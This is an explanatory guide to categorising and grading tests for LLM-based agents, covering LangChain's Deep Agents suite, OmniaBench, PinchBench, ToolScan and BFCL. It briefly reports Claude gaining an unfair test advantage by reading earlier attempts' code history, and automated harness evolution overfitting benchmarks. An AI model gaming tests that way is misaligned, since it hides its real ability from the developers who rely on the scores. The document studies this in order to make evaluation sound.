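# Which capabilities to test in LLM-based agents, and how to categorise them

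## What an agent evaluation suite is and why its tasks are sorted

A large language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop, where the model selects an action, receives the result and selects another until the task ends. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search document collections and manage calendars. An evaluation suite is a collection of tests for an agent. Its maintainers often group the tests under headings such as "memory" or "tool use" and report a score for each heading. The choice of headings affects what developers learn from a test run and, over time, what they build.

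### One run of an agent

*How we build evals for Deep Agents* (Trivedy, Daugherty and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a simple request, "What is the current time and weather where I live?" The model receives this question with its standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use. Nothing in this text identifies the user, so the model first produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function, in this case one that looks up the user. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and calls a second tool to find the user's location. It can then request the time and the weather together, since neither depends on the other, and write its answer. The ideal run takes four steps, four tool calls and about eight seconds.

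*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the software runs it, appends the output and queries the model again. If the reply is a message to the user, the turn ends. Each query includes the conversation so far, so the text grows with every step. A single turn can involve hundreds of tool calls and fill the context window, which is the maximum amount of text, input and output together, that a model can handle in one query. Codex then uses compaction, which replaces the earlier text with a shorter version. Compaction can lose details that the agent needs later, so it is also worth testing.

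The harness is the software around the model. It comprises the prompts, the tools and their descriptions, the memory store and the rules for managing context. *The Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) instead reserves "harness" for the code that runs the loop and "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions, but notes that products such as Claude Code and Codex use "harness" for all of it. The broad sense is more useful for testing, because any part of the software can change a result. LangChain, the company where Trivedy works, moved its coding agent from the top 30 to the top five on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 by changing only the harness. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI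 agents* also points out.

### Tasks, graders and what they measure

A task is one test item, consisting of an instruction, a starting environment and a grader, which decides whether the run succeeded. In an example from LangChain's *Evaluating Deep Agents* (2025), a user tells a calendar agent never to schedule meetings before 9 am. The grader makes three checks. A script searches the trajectory (the full record of messages, tool calls, results and final answer) for an edit to the file `memories.md`. A judging model checks whether the final message tells the user about the change. Then a judging model or a text search for "9am" checks that the file contains the preference.

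Any one of these checks would miss some failures if used alone. An agent can promise to remember something and then write nothing down, or it can edit the right file but put the wrong content in it. Anthropic gives a similar example of a flight-booking agent, whose last message may say the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. The starting environment also needs care. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the record of code changes from earlier attempts.

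The calendar task also helps to separate capability, category and domain:

- Its domain, meaning its subject area or setting, is calendar scheduling.
- The capability it calls on is saving a stated preference for later use, which an agent would need just as much in travel booking or procurement.
- Its category is the heading under which a suite files it, for instance `memory`. A category may match one capability or take in several.

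(Some authors use these words differently. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, use "domain" for a group of capabilities, such as reasoning or memory.)

An evaluator can look up a task's category or domain, but has to infer an agent's capabilities from which tasks it passes and fails. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) classes capabilities as constructs, the social-science term for quantities that, unlike height, cannot be measured directly. Labelling twenty tasks "memory" does not establish that they measure a single ability, or that the ability is memory.

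### The seven categories of the Deep Agents suite

LangChain publishes an open-source harness, Deep Agents, which works with models from different providers. In March 2026 Trivedy and colleagues described the suite with which they test it and listed these categories:

| Category | What its tasks test |
|---|---|
| `file_operations` | Using the tools that read, write, edit, list and search files; making several calls at once; reading long files in portions |
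| `retrieval` | Finding information spread over several files; choosing how to search; combining documents when one fact leads to the next |
| `tool_use` | Picking the right tool; chaining calls over several steps; keeping track of the state of things from turn to turn |
| `memory` | Recalling information that the testers stored beforehand; picking up preferences the user only implied; saving what will matter later |
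| `conversation` | Asking a clarifying question when a request is vague; keeping up a long dialogue while taking the correct actions |
| `summarization` | Coping when a run outgrows the context window; triggering a summary; recovering information after compaction |
| `unit_tests` | Whether the harness's own machinery works, for example whether it passes on the system prompt and routes work to subagents (helper agents) |

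The last category checks LangChain's code. Any model passes these checks, so the team excludes them from the scores it uses to compare models. The other six categories test what a model can do inside this harness. Some of their tasks finish in a single step, while others run for ten turns or more with a second model playing the user.

The tasks come from mistakes that LangChain's staff found while using their own agents, from public benchmarks, and from tests the team wrote by hand. Trivedy and colleagues advise grouping tasks by what they test rather than by where they came from. They give the example of two public benchmarks, FRAMES, whose tasks measure retrieval, and BFCL, whose tasks measure tool use. If both were tagged "external benchmarks" and the score under that tag fell, a developer couldn't tell from the score which of the two abilities had got worse. The advice still leaves open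 whether to group tasks by capability, domain or kind of error.

LangChain has since put more of its effort into longer end-to-end benchmarks, though according to *How We Benchmark Deep Agents* (Hollon and Chase, 2026), it keeps a capability suite alongside them.

### What the categories are for

Trivedy and colleagues want a "middle view" of an agent, between one overall score and the individual runs. Suppose two agents each pass 80 of 100 tasks, ten of which test memory. The first fails a few tasks in every category, while the second fails all ten memory tasks and ten others. Their totals are the same, but a company that wants an assistant to remember its customers should prefer the first. Reading all 200 runs would also reveal this difference, but it would take far more work.

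Sorting tasks can also save money, because a developer can use the category tags to run only part of the suite. Every task requires running a real agent, and the cost grows with each model and each version of the harness. For an agent that mostly processes local files, Trivedy and colleagues suggest running only the `file_operations` and `tool_use` tasks.

Categories also help with diagnosis. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), warns that developers often run a large end-to-end benchmark, see the composite score move by a few points and have "no idea why it changed". It recommends adding small behavioural tests that each check one observable action, such as whether the agent searched the web when the user asked about today's weather. *Better Harness* (Trivedy, 2026) describes LangChain's procedure, in which developers use category scores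 for the aggregate picture and then read the trajectories to find out what went wrong. The category scores can help them decide which trajectories to read first.

### How tests shape the agent

Trivedy and colleagues warn that an evaluation suite changes the agent it measures: "Every eval is a vector that shifts the behavior of your agentic system." ("Eval" is short for evaluation and here means a single task.) If a test of efficient file reading fails, a developer will probably reword the system prompt or the description of the `read_file` tool until the test passes. The new wording then stays in the harness and reaches the model in unrelated runs. The team concludes that more tests do not necessarily make a better agent, and that hundreds of indiscriminate ones can produce an illusion of progress.

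Trivedy gives examples from an automated version of this process, run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5. The agent was failing tests about recurring reports because it asked for schedules that the user had already given, so the loop added the instruction "Do not ask for details the user already supplied." In another test, the agent had to search for something and then send an email, but it kept searching. The fix was an instruction to stop issuing near-duplicate searches once it had enough for a short summary. Both rules are sensible, but they push the agent towards acting sooner, and without tests that reward asking or searching further, the suite would not show when they had pushed it too far. Anthropic met this problem with web search in Claude. A suite that only tests whether the agent searches when it should may produce an agent that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions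 that the model should answer from what it already knows.

The pressure can also produce changes that help only with the tests. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, studied harness evolution, in which one agent repeatedly edits another's harness and keeps the version that scores best on a fixed set of tasks. They divided each gain into three parts. They measured overfitting by disabling the shortcuts they could find in the new harness and seeing how far the score fell. They measured the effect of extra computation by giving the old harness as much computation as the new one used. The remainder was an upper bound on general improvement. Across the 21 settings with statistically significant gains, overfitting explained 54% of the gain on average and extra computation 14%.

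Their extreme case comes from ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household chores. One harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, including a table of likely locations for 47 kinds of object, and reached 100% success on the tasks used for tuning without calling the model. Results were better on software-engineering tasks, where most of the gain remained after both deductions, although two of those harnesses did worse than the originals on tasks held back from the tuning. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, likewise found limited transfer to held-out tasks on Terminal-Bench, but real benefits on long games, where feedback is more detailed.

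These percentages come from automatic search, which optimises for a score more narrowly than most people would, so they should not be applied to a suite that developers maintain by hand. Still, a developer who edits a prompt until a test passes is following a slower version of the same process. Trivedy recommends holding back some tasks in each category so that the team can check a change against tasks that did not prompt it. Trivedy also recommends having a person review the result.

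The list of categories affects what developers work on, as well as describing the results. A category with many tasks produces many failures, which developers then try to fix. If an ability has no category and no tasks, developers are unlikely to work on it, and a change made for another reason can damage it without anyone noticing.

### Three questions for a set of categories

A test suite can leave out some of the abilities it is supposed to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls this fault "construct underrepresentation" when it occurs in a single test. Research also covers abilities unevenly. When Fang and colleagues mapped 15,934 papers on language models to 14 groups of capabilities, reasoning was a direct subject of 21.3% of the papers, while six of the groups each appeared in fewer than 2%. A team that borrows its tests from published work may inherit those gaps.

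If models always rank in the same order on `retrieval` and `tool_use`, the two categories may be measuring the same thing. Checking whether categories differ is part of assessing construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability in its name. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities often agreed as closely as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability. The study used only single-turn tests, so the result may not hold for agents, but it is a good reason to check before treating two category scores as separate findings.

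Finally, a developer often can't tell from a low score what to fix. Fang and colleagues describe benchmark scores as "often descriptive but not diagnostic", since a model that fails a reasoning task may have failed at reasoning, at memory or at coordinating the two. Similarly, if the calendar agent books a meeting for 8 am, it may never have recognised the user's remark as something to save, may have saved it in the wrong file, or may have saved it correctly and never read it back. All three faults would lower the `memory` score by the same amount, but the first calls for a change to the prompt, the second perhaps for a clearer tool description, and the third for a change in how the harness loads stored memories.

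## Choose what to sort the tasks by

A suite's maintainers can sort the same tasks in several ways, and their choice determines what a low score means. Schemes from 2025 and 2026 sort tasks by the part of the harness they exercise, by cognitive function, by kind of job, by the combination of what a test evaluates and how, or along several axes at once. Most schemes mix these bases to some extent.

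### Part of the harness

The categories in LangChain's Deep Agents suite mostly match parts of the software, so a developer who sees a low `summarization` score knows to check the compaction prompts and code first. The `retrieval` and `conversation` categories match less well, because an agent searches documents with the same tools that `file_operations` tests, and whether it asks a clarifying question depends mainly on the model and the system prompt.

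A recent experiment supports scoring the parts of a harness separately. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) ran the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in eight harnesses and in a bare loop, on 1,040 tasks, many of which involve simulated services such as email, a calendar or a stock inventory. Average scores ranged from 53.2% to 69.0%. The paper also grouped the tasks by the combination of services they require. On one combination, the coding agent Claude Code averaged 71% and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, only 15%, although their overall scores were close (67.0% and 64.2%). That result could be more useful to OpenClaw's developers than the overall score, because it narrows the search for faults to how their harness handles a few services.

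The model can still cause a low score under a component's heading. Running several models in the same harness helps to show whether the model or the component is responsible. If they all do badly on `summarization`, the compaction code is a likely cause. If only one does, that model's trajectories are a good place to start. Component headings are also hard to reuse across harnesses. For example, a test that looks for an edit to `memories.md` is of no use for a harness that stores memories in a database.

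### Cognitive function

Researchers more often group tests by the mental function they call on. Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, organised part of the literature around four functions:

- **Planning and multi-step reasoning:** breaking a problem into smaller steps and working out a path through them.
- **Tool use:** recognising that a request needs a tool, selecting one, filling in its arguments and using the result.
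- **Self-reflection:** changing course in response to feedback.
- **Memory:** keeping information available across a long document, a conversation or several sessions.

These headings apply to any harness and any subject, so they suit people who compare or train models. A low planning score suggests what kind of training a model needs. It is less useful to someone who maintains a harness, because they could respond by rewriting the system prompt, adding a to-do list or switching models.

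The functions are also hard to test separately. According to the survey, planning benchmarks show that an agent must track a task's state and recover from its own errors, abilities that are close to memory and self-reflection. The survey lists HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several documents, under planning, and again under memory because another benchmark uses it to test whether agents improve with experience. The tests of self-reflection are the weakest. Early studies typically gave a model feedback and checked whether its final answer became correct, but the improvement could depend on the prompt's wording.

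The version published in July 2026, *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, keeps all four functions, though its abstract mentions only planning and tool use, as examples. It divides memory into episodic (past interactions), semantic (facts) and procedural (how to do things), whereas the 2025 version distinguished short-term from long-term memory. It also calls the lack of a standard benchmark for self-reflection a critical gap. A new section compares benchmarks by their data source, environment, agent interface, metric and treatment of safety, which can all affect a score but are left out of a list of functions.

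### Kind of job

PinchBench sorts its tasks by the kind of work a user might give an agent. Kilo Code, a company that offers a hosted version of OpenClaw, built the benchmark to help customers choose among more than 500 models. The first version had 23 tasks in eight categories: productivity, research, writing, coding, analysis, email, memory and skills (add-on packages for OpenClaw). In one task, the agent must turn a sentence into a valid calendar file. In others, it must rank a batch of emails by urgency, find five real technology conferences, write a Python script that fetches the weather, or create the folders and files for a new project.

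Someone choosing an email assistant can respond to a low `email` score by picking another model. The score is less informative for a developer, because failing to find something in the archive and misjudging what was urgent both lower it.

Sorting tasks by job lets a maintainer compare the list with what people actually do. Kilo's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* (2026) describes such a comparison, which drew on more than 780 items about OpenClaw use on the company's site. Kilo then expanded the benchmark to 148 tasks, adding work with spreadsheet data, meeting records, software deployment and server logs. PinchBench's release notes for a trial build of version 2.0 list separate categories for spreadsheets, logs and meetings, and no longer have one for email. Such changes keep a benchmark relevant, but they alter what its total measures and make totals harder to compare over time. The 24 new log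 tasks make up 16% of the suite, so they would have that much weight in a plain average, even for a user who never looks at a server log. Kilo's leaderboard avoids this problem by letting users compare models on only the tasks they select.

Auto-ClawEval, the benchmark behind the harness comparison by Li and colleagues, has a longer list of 24 categories:

| Tasks in each category | Categories |
|---|---|
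| 100 to 140 | `finance`, `ops`, `office_qa` |
| 50 to 80 | `communication`, `productivity`, `workflow`, `ocr`, `operations`, `safety`, `terminal` |
| 20 to 30 | `research`, `comprehension`, `compliance`, `security`, `knowledge`, `coding`, `content`, `synthesis`, `procurement` |
| 10 | `rewriting`, `data_analysis`, `file_ops`, `memory`, `organization` |

Some of these are jobs or business functions, such as `finance` and `procurement`. Others, such as `memory` and `comprehension`, are closer to cognitive functions, while `terminal` is an interface, `ocr` (reading text from images) is a technique, and `safety` is a requirement that could apply to any task. Several pairs are hard to tell apart. `ops` covers dashboards and system monitoring, while `operations` covers configuring infrastructure. A task about a long report could fit either `office_qa` or `comprehension`.

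This matters little in a catalogue meant to show variety, but it matters more when someone compares the scores. `finance` has 14 times as many tasks as `memory`, and a finance task may also require the agent to remember something, so a weakness in memory could lower both scores. Li and colleagues used the 34 combinations of services instead of the 24 categories in their chart of results.

### What to evaluate, and how

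Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, propose a scheme with two dimensions. The authors work at SAP Labs, part of the business-software company SAP. One dimension contains the objectives of an evaluation:

- **Behaviour**, which they judge from the outside: whether the agent completes the task, the quality of its output, and its speed and cost.
- **Capabilities**: tool use, planning and reasoning, memory, and collaboration between agents.
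- **Reliability**: whether the agent succeeds consistently when it repeats a task, and whether it copes with altered inputs and failing tools.
- **Safety and alignment**, including compliance with laws and company policies.

The other dimension covers the test method, which is whether the agent responds to fixed inputs or interacts with someone, where the data come from, how the evaluator computes the metric, which software supports the test, and whether it runs in a simulation or on live systems. An evaluator could test memory with questions about a stored conversation or with a simulated user who refers back to something said an hour earlier. If an agent passes the first test and fails the second, the interaction may be the cause.

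The scheme lets companies include requirements that lists of jobs and components tend to omit. An agent might complete a purchase correctly after reading salary records that the employee giving the instruction had no right to see. It would pass a test of task completion but fail a test of compliance. Low scores can also help identify what an agent needs to improve. An agent that succeeds on most tasks once but seldom five times in a row probably has the necessary skill but needs to become more dependable.

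Most of these objectives work better as measurements on every task than as categories of task, because a single run can yield a completion score, a cost and a safety violation. Li and colleagues use this approach in Auto-ClawEval. They calculate the score for each task as

safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness).

Safety is 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action and 1 otherwise, so a single violation reduces the score to 0. Completion is a weighted sum of checks on what the agent did and produced. To test robustness, the simulated services return errors on a quarter of calls, and the grader measures the share of these errors from which the agent recovers. All eight models in the main comparison scored 100% for robustness, so this measure did not distinguish them. Safety ranged from 87% to 93% and completion from 36% to 57%, so a single combined score would have hidden which measures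 the models differed on.

The two surveys also use the term "tool use" for different abilities. Mohammadi and colleagues restrict it to calling a single tool and put the choice of a sequence of tools under planning. Yehudai and colleagues discuss chains of dependent calls under tool use, and LangChain's `tool_use` category includes them too. An agent that makes single calls well but chains them badly could therefore get a high tool-use score in one suite and a low one in another. A suite that publishes a tool-use score should also publish its definition of tool use.

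### Several axes at once

*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, July 2026) labels every task along three axes. The benchmark comes from Huawei's cloud division, Peking University and several partners.

The domain axis records the setting of each task. Its 90 broad domains, divided into 354 narrow ones, fall into three groups: consumer services, industry-specific business systems, and general office work. The consumer domains come from app store categories, while the others draw on industry classifications, workplace templates and GDPval, a benchmark of occupational tasks. Gaia2, an earlier benchmark of simulated phone apps, has only ten domains.

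The capability axis has ten entries: task understanding, information gathering, planning and decision making, state management, tool use, programming, data analysis, document handling, interactive collaboration, and reliability and safety. The difficulty axis has eight factors that can make a task hard:

1. an ambiguous goal or unstated constraints
2. similar tools, or arguments that the agent must infer
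3. large amounts of structured data
4. evidence spread over long texts or many files
5. long chains of steps that may need replanning
6. sources that contradict one another
7. information that emerges only during the task
8. risky actions that call for confirmation or refusal

*AgentOmnia* (2026), a companion paper by the Huawei team, combines the axes in one coordinate:

Z = (D, C, δ), where D = (s, d₁, d₂).

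The domain D consists of the group s, the broad domain d₁ and the narrow domain d₂. C is a set of one or more of the ten capabilities. The difficulty vector δ has one entry for each of the eight difficulty factors, equal to 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent. For example, a task with contradictory sources and a risky action has δ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1).

The Huawei team separates difficulty from capability because the same ability can be easy or hard to exercise. Reading a document is a capability, and scattering the evidence over many files makes that harder. Suppose a suite's document tasks all use long files and its data-analysis tasks all use short tables. A low document score could then result from poor document handling or from the length of the files. If the suite also included short document tasks and labelled length separately, an evaluator could compare the long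 tasks with the short ones. The team assigns difficulty factors based on the task's design rather than on how many steps agents take or how often they fail, because those measures would make a task seem easier whenever a better model was tested.

Some difficulty factors still overlap with capabilities. A task with the factor "long chains of steps that may need replanning" will almost always need the capability "planning and decision making". Similarly, a task with the risk factor will almost always need the capability "reliability and safety".

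Shen and colleagues tested 22 models between 29 June and 15 July 2026 on a hard subset of 644 tasks. For most tasks the grader has a list of requirements, and a run passes only if it meets them all. The four best models scored as follows, in percent (the task counts for the three domain groups follow from the published percentages):

| Model | All tasks (644) | Business (323) | Consumer (215) | Employee (106) | Optimisation (60) |
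|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 60.5 | 48.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 51.9 | 65.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 55.8 | 57.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 58.2 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 38.3 |

Only 13 tasks separate first place from fourth. Repeated runs of two other models had standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.7 percentage points, so the order of the top four could easily change. The differences are larger within groups of tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 leads overall but comes ninth on employee tasks, where GPT-5.5 is first. The last column contains optimisation tasks, which ask for the best schedule, allocation or selection under constraints. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 39 of these and GLM-5.2 only 16, although their totals differ by two tasks. The gap between these two models is smaller in each of the three domain groups. Optimisation is not on any of the three axes; these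 tasks form a group because the team used a separate procedure to construct them.

Shen and colleagues also compared four models in ten broad domains. GLM-5.2 was best in shopping and healthcare; Claude Opus 4.7 in productivity, lifestyle and navigation; Qwen3.7-Max in IT; and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in travel, banking and business. They conclude that no model dominates everywhere. That may well be true, but the hard subset averages only seven tasks per domain, and one extra success out of seven raises the score by 14 points. Someone choosing a model for a travel company should therefore run more travel tasks before relying on the travel result.

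### One procurement request in five schemes

One request shows how the schemes differ. An office manager writes, "Order 40 docking stations from an approved supplier for at most €6,000, and check with me before you place the order." The agent has tools for searching a catalogue and placing orders, and a folder of purchasing documents that contains two lists of approved suppliers, one out of date.

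| Basis | Where the request belongs |
|---|---|
| Part of the harness (Deep Agents) | `tool_use`, because the agent must chain catalogue and ordering calls; also `retrieval`, because it must find the right list |
| Cognitive function (Yehudai and colleagues) | Planning and tool use; self-reflection too, if the system rejects an order and the agent has to correct it |
| Kind of job | `procurement` in Auto-ClawEval, though `workflow` also fits; probably `productivity` in PinchBench, which has no heading for purchasing |
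| What and how (Mohammadi and colleagues) | Task completion and policy compliance, in an interactive test with a simulated user and a check of the order database |
| Several axes (OmniaBench) | D = business, procurement, and a narrow domain such as supplier orders; C = task understanding, information gathering, planning, state management, tool use and interactive collaboration; δ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) |

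*AgentOmnia* uses a procurement request as an example of a task that requires several capabilities, and names the first five in this set. The sixth is included because the agent has to ask for confirmation.

Suppose the agent's only mistake is to rely on the old list, so it orders from a supplier the company has dropped. In the Deep Agents suite, the failure would lower `tool_use`, `retrieval` or both, depending on how the maintainers had tagged the task. In Auto-ClawEval it would lower `procurement`, as an arithmetic mistake would. Under the scheme of Mohammadi and colleagues, the evaluator would see a violation of purchasing policy, from which a manager could judge how serious the mistake is but a developer could learn little about its cause. OmniaBench would count the failure against all six capabilities.

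Only the difficulty vector has a label close to the real cause, "sources that contradict one another", and one failure would not reveal it. The evaluator would have to see that the agent also fails tasks with contradictory sources in other domains and does better on similar tasks without them, which takes many tasks of both kinds. With a single failed run, reading the trajectory is a quicker way to find the cause under any scheme.

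### A flat list or several axes

A flat list gives each task one label from a short set. It is easy to maintain, since a contributor can label a new task in seconds, and its scores fit on one line. Its main weakness is that tasks with the same label usually have other things in common. They may all be long, or all come from the same benchmark, so readers can't tell from the score which shared feature caused the failures.

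Using several axes can separate such features, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. OmniaBench's 90 broad domains, ten capabilities and eight difficulty factors give 7,200 combinations of one label from each axis, while the full benchmark has 1,431 tasks. If each task had five capability labels and three difficulty labels, it would count in 15 combinations, and the average combination would contain about three tasks. With the 354 narrow domains, the average would be less than one. For the hard subset, Shen and colleagues kept one multi-turn task for each narrow domain, so the subset is broad but provides very little evidence about any one domain. In practice, evaluators will compare results along one axis at a time and combine two axes only where they have planned for it.

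Generating tasks automatically makes it cheaper to fill the gaps. Li and colleagues produced their 1,040 tasks for about $80 in model fees, or eight cents each, and their software can take a request for, say, ten email tasks of medium difficulty. The quality of the tasks is harder to establish. A judging model rated how well each task's instructions, tools and scoring matched, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.59. The human-written tasks in Claw-Eval, the benchmark they modelled theirs on, averaged 0.51, but the judge could not inspect the code that grades those tasks, so the comparison favours the generated ones. A team that fills empty combinations this way will save money on writing tasks but will need to spend some of it on checking them.

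The claim that several axes are more diagnostic also needs evidence that the diagnosis leads to better agents. *AgentOmnia* provides a little. The Huawei team used the coordinates to plan 52,361 training tasks and trained a mid-sized open model, whose score on the hard subset of OmniaBench rose from 9.2% to 37.1%. The model improved in 76 of the 90 broad domains and on every capability and difficulty factor. This broad gain shows that the training worked, but not that the labels had located particular weaknesses. In a separate, more direct test of this, the team turned the model's failures into specifications for new training tasks. After one round, the new data matched the diagnosed weaknesses better and the overall score rose modestly, a result the team calls preliminary.

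For most suites, a sensible compromise is to give each task one main category, plus a few tags for features that the maintainers suspect of causing failures, such as a very long input or contradictory sources. *AgentOmnia* does something similar on its difficulty axis. Each task keeps all its difficulty labels, but one is marked as primary so that the team can also produce counts that include each task only once.

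### Choosing by purpose

The best basis is usually the one that matches what the reader of the score can change.

The main categories should match the harness's components, as most of LangChain's do, because a maintainer can change those components. If the maintainer can't name a prompt, tool or piece of code to inspect after a low score, the category is probably too broad or sorts tasks by something other than components. Cognitive categories are more useful to a team that trains the model itself and can change what it learns.

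Someone choosing a model can't repair it but can select another one, so the categories should be the jobs the model will do, weighted by how often each will come up. Every candidate should attempt the same tasks in the harness the company intends to use, since the results of Li and colleagues show how much the harness can matter. Kilo found that the first PinchBench leaderboard could compare agents on different tasks, because it averaged only the tasks a run had completed. An agent that scored 100% on one easy task would have ranked above one that scored 94.8% on all 23.

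Outsiders, such as customers, auditors or regulators, mostly have to decide whether to rely on an agent and for what. A `summarization` score means little to them. A report for them should group tasks into domains they recognise and, for each domain, give results on the objectives that Mohammadi and colleagues list: how often the agent completes the task, whether it does so consistently, which rules it breaks and what it costs. Agents with similar success rates can differ greatly in cost. On OmniaBench, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 39 tool-call steps per task and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 64. The report should also state the number of tasks behind each figure, because outsiders cannot otherwise tell a result based on 300 tasks from one based on seven.

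## Write tests for tool calls and file handling

A low `tool_use` score doesn't show whether the agent called a tool it didn't need, picked the wrong tool, filled in a wrong value or misread a correct result. Small tests that each cover one step can separate these faults, and longer tasks can check whether the agent can combine the steps.

### The steps of tool use

| Step | Example task | Grader |
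|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a tool is needed | Find the area of a triangle with a base of 10 m and a height of 5 m; the only tool computes body mass index from weight and height | Passes if the agent makes no tool call |
| Choosing the tool | Find a patent by title and date; one tool searches by title, another by title and date | Compares the name of the tool with the expected name |
| Filling in arguments | Find jokes about food, in ascending order of score | Parses the call and checks that the category is `food` and the order is `asc` |
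| Reading the result | State one city's population, given a stored result that lists ten cities | Compares the number in the answer with the right entry |
| Chaining calls | "What's the weather where I live?"; one tool returns the user's city, another a city's weather | Checks that the weather call uses the city from the first result |
| Running independent calls in parallel | Give the time and the weather in a known city | Checks that both calls appear in the same model reply |
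| Tracking state | Move `report.txt` to the archive folder; in the next turn, add a line to the report | Checks that the archived file has the new line and that no second copy exists |

The triangle task comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark of tool use. The patent and joke tasks follow examples in *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark by Salesforce researchers.

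Most of these tests need only one step of the agent's loop. The tester supplies the conversation up to the decision being tested, lets the model produce its next action and stops the run before the tool executes. About half of the tests that LangChain wrote for four applications in 2025 were of this kind. Testing state tracking usually takes several turns, and a second user message written in advance may make no sense if the agent's first reply is unexpected. LangChain's tests therefore check each turn and stop early if the agent has deviated from the expected path.

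The graders also need some care. Like Anthropic's web search tests, the triangle task needs counterparts for which a tool is necessary. A grader for arguments should accept equivalent values, since "NYC" and "New York" may both work. (If the request leaves out a required value, the agent should usually ask for it, which is a matter for tests of conversation.)

Tests of how an agent reads tool results should include errors as well as data. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks and logged 177,700 tool results, including 24,510 errors (14%). A test could return a rate-limit error, then fail an agent that repeats the same call five times and pass one that waits or tries another source.

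### Matching the steps to ToolScan's errors

Kokane and colleagues gave 13 models 150 requests about films, patents, spaceflight and other subjects, and sorted their mistakes into seven types. The models are now old, but researchers still use the list. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, draw on it in a synthesis of 27 papers about agent failures. ("API call" here means a tool call.)

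| Error type | Example | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient API calls | Looks up a film but not where to stream it | Chaining calls, or choosing the tool |
| Incorrect argument value | Requests jokes about the workplace instead of food | Filling in arguments |
| Incorrect argument name | Writes `releasestart` where the tool expects `startyear` | Filling in arguments |
| Incorrect argument type | Sends the text "True" instead of the logical value | Filling in arguments |
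| Repeated API calls | Makes the same failing call again and again | Reading the result |
| Incorrect function name | Calls a tool that doesn't exist | Choosing the tool |
| Invalid format | Writes a call that the software can't parse | Any step that produces a call |

Insufficient calls were the most common error, and Kokane and colleagues found two causes. Some models answered only part of a multi-part request. Others confused similar tools and never made the call the task needed. A developer might fix the first fault with a line in the system prompt and the second by renaming the tools. Models did worse in environments where the tools had similar names, which supports renaming. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) separates errors more clearly, with one type for picking an unsuitable tool and another for calling a tool that doesn't exist.

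Three of ToolScan's seven error types concern arguments. None of the seven covers a needless call, a misread result, a missed chance to run calls in parallel or a mistake about the current state. Tests based only on this list would therefore leave several steps untested.

### How BFCL divides and scores its tasks

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that turns each call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured form of the code, and compares it with the expected call. The grader can cover thousands of functions because it doesn't have to run them. BFCL has grown from single calls to longer tasks. According to Salesforce, which has worked with the Berkeley team on an audio version, the second release added functions and requests from outside contributors, and the third added multi-turn conversations. Version 4 added web search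 and memory.

EvalScope is a software package that runs the benchmark. Its documentation, *BFCL-v4*, lists 5,106 test items in 22 subsets; 16 of the items are unscored. The table groups the scored items and adds results for Granite 4.1 3B, a small IBM model. These results come from *TOUMAII* (2026), a paper on training data for tool calls.

| Section | Items | Weight | What the agent must do | Granite score (%) |
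|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live | 1,150 | 10% | Make one or more calls in a single turn, mostly in Python | 87.0 |
| Live | 1,351 | 10% | Do the same with functions from outside contributors | 76.5 |
| Irrelevance | 1,124 | 10% | Recognise that no available function fits | 76.0 |
| Multi-turn | 800 | 30% | Act over several turns, sometimes with a missing function, a missing argument or a very long context | 23.0 |
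| Web search | 200 | 20% | Search the web and answer a question | 1.0 (no search service) |
| Memory | 465 | 20% | Answer 155 questions with each of three memory stores | 33.6 |

The non-live and live sections contain about half of the items but carry only a fifth of the weight. Granite's results suggest why the Berkeley team might have chosen this weighting. The model scored 87.0% on non-live requests but 23.0% on multi-turn tasks, so its skill with single calls is a poor guide to how it would manage a conversation. Granite has only about three billion parameters, so its scores don't indicate what the best models can do.

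The overall score needs care, because some teams leave sections out. Granite's overall score of 37.8 counts web search at close to zero, since the tests ran without the search service. *ImproveAnyTask* (2026) deals with the same gap by removing web search and dividing the remaining weighted scores by 0.8. For Granite, that gives

(0.1 × 87.0 + 0.1 × 76.5 + 0.1 × 76.0 + 0.3 × 23.0 + 0.2 × 33.6) / 0.8 = 47.0.

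Excluding memory as well would raise the score to 51.4. The same model with the same answers can therefore score 38, 47 or 51, depending on what the total includes.

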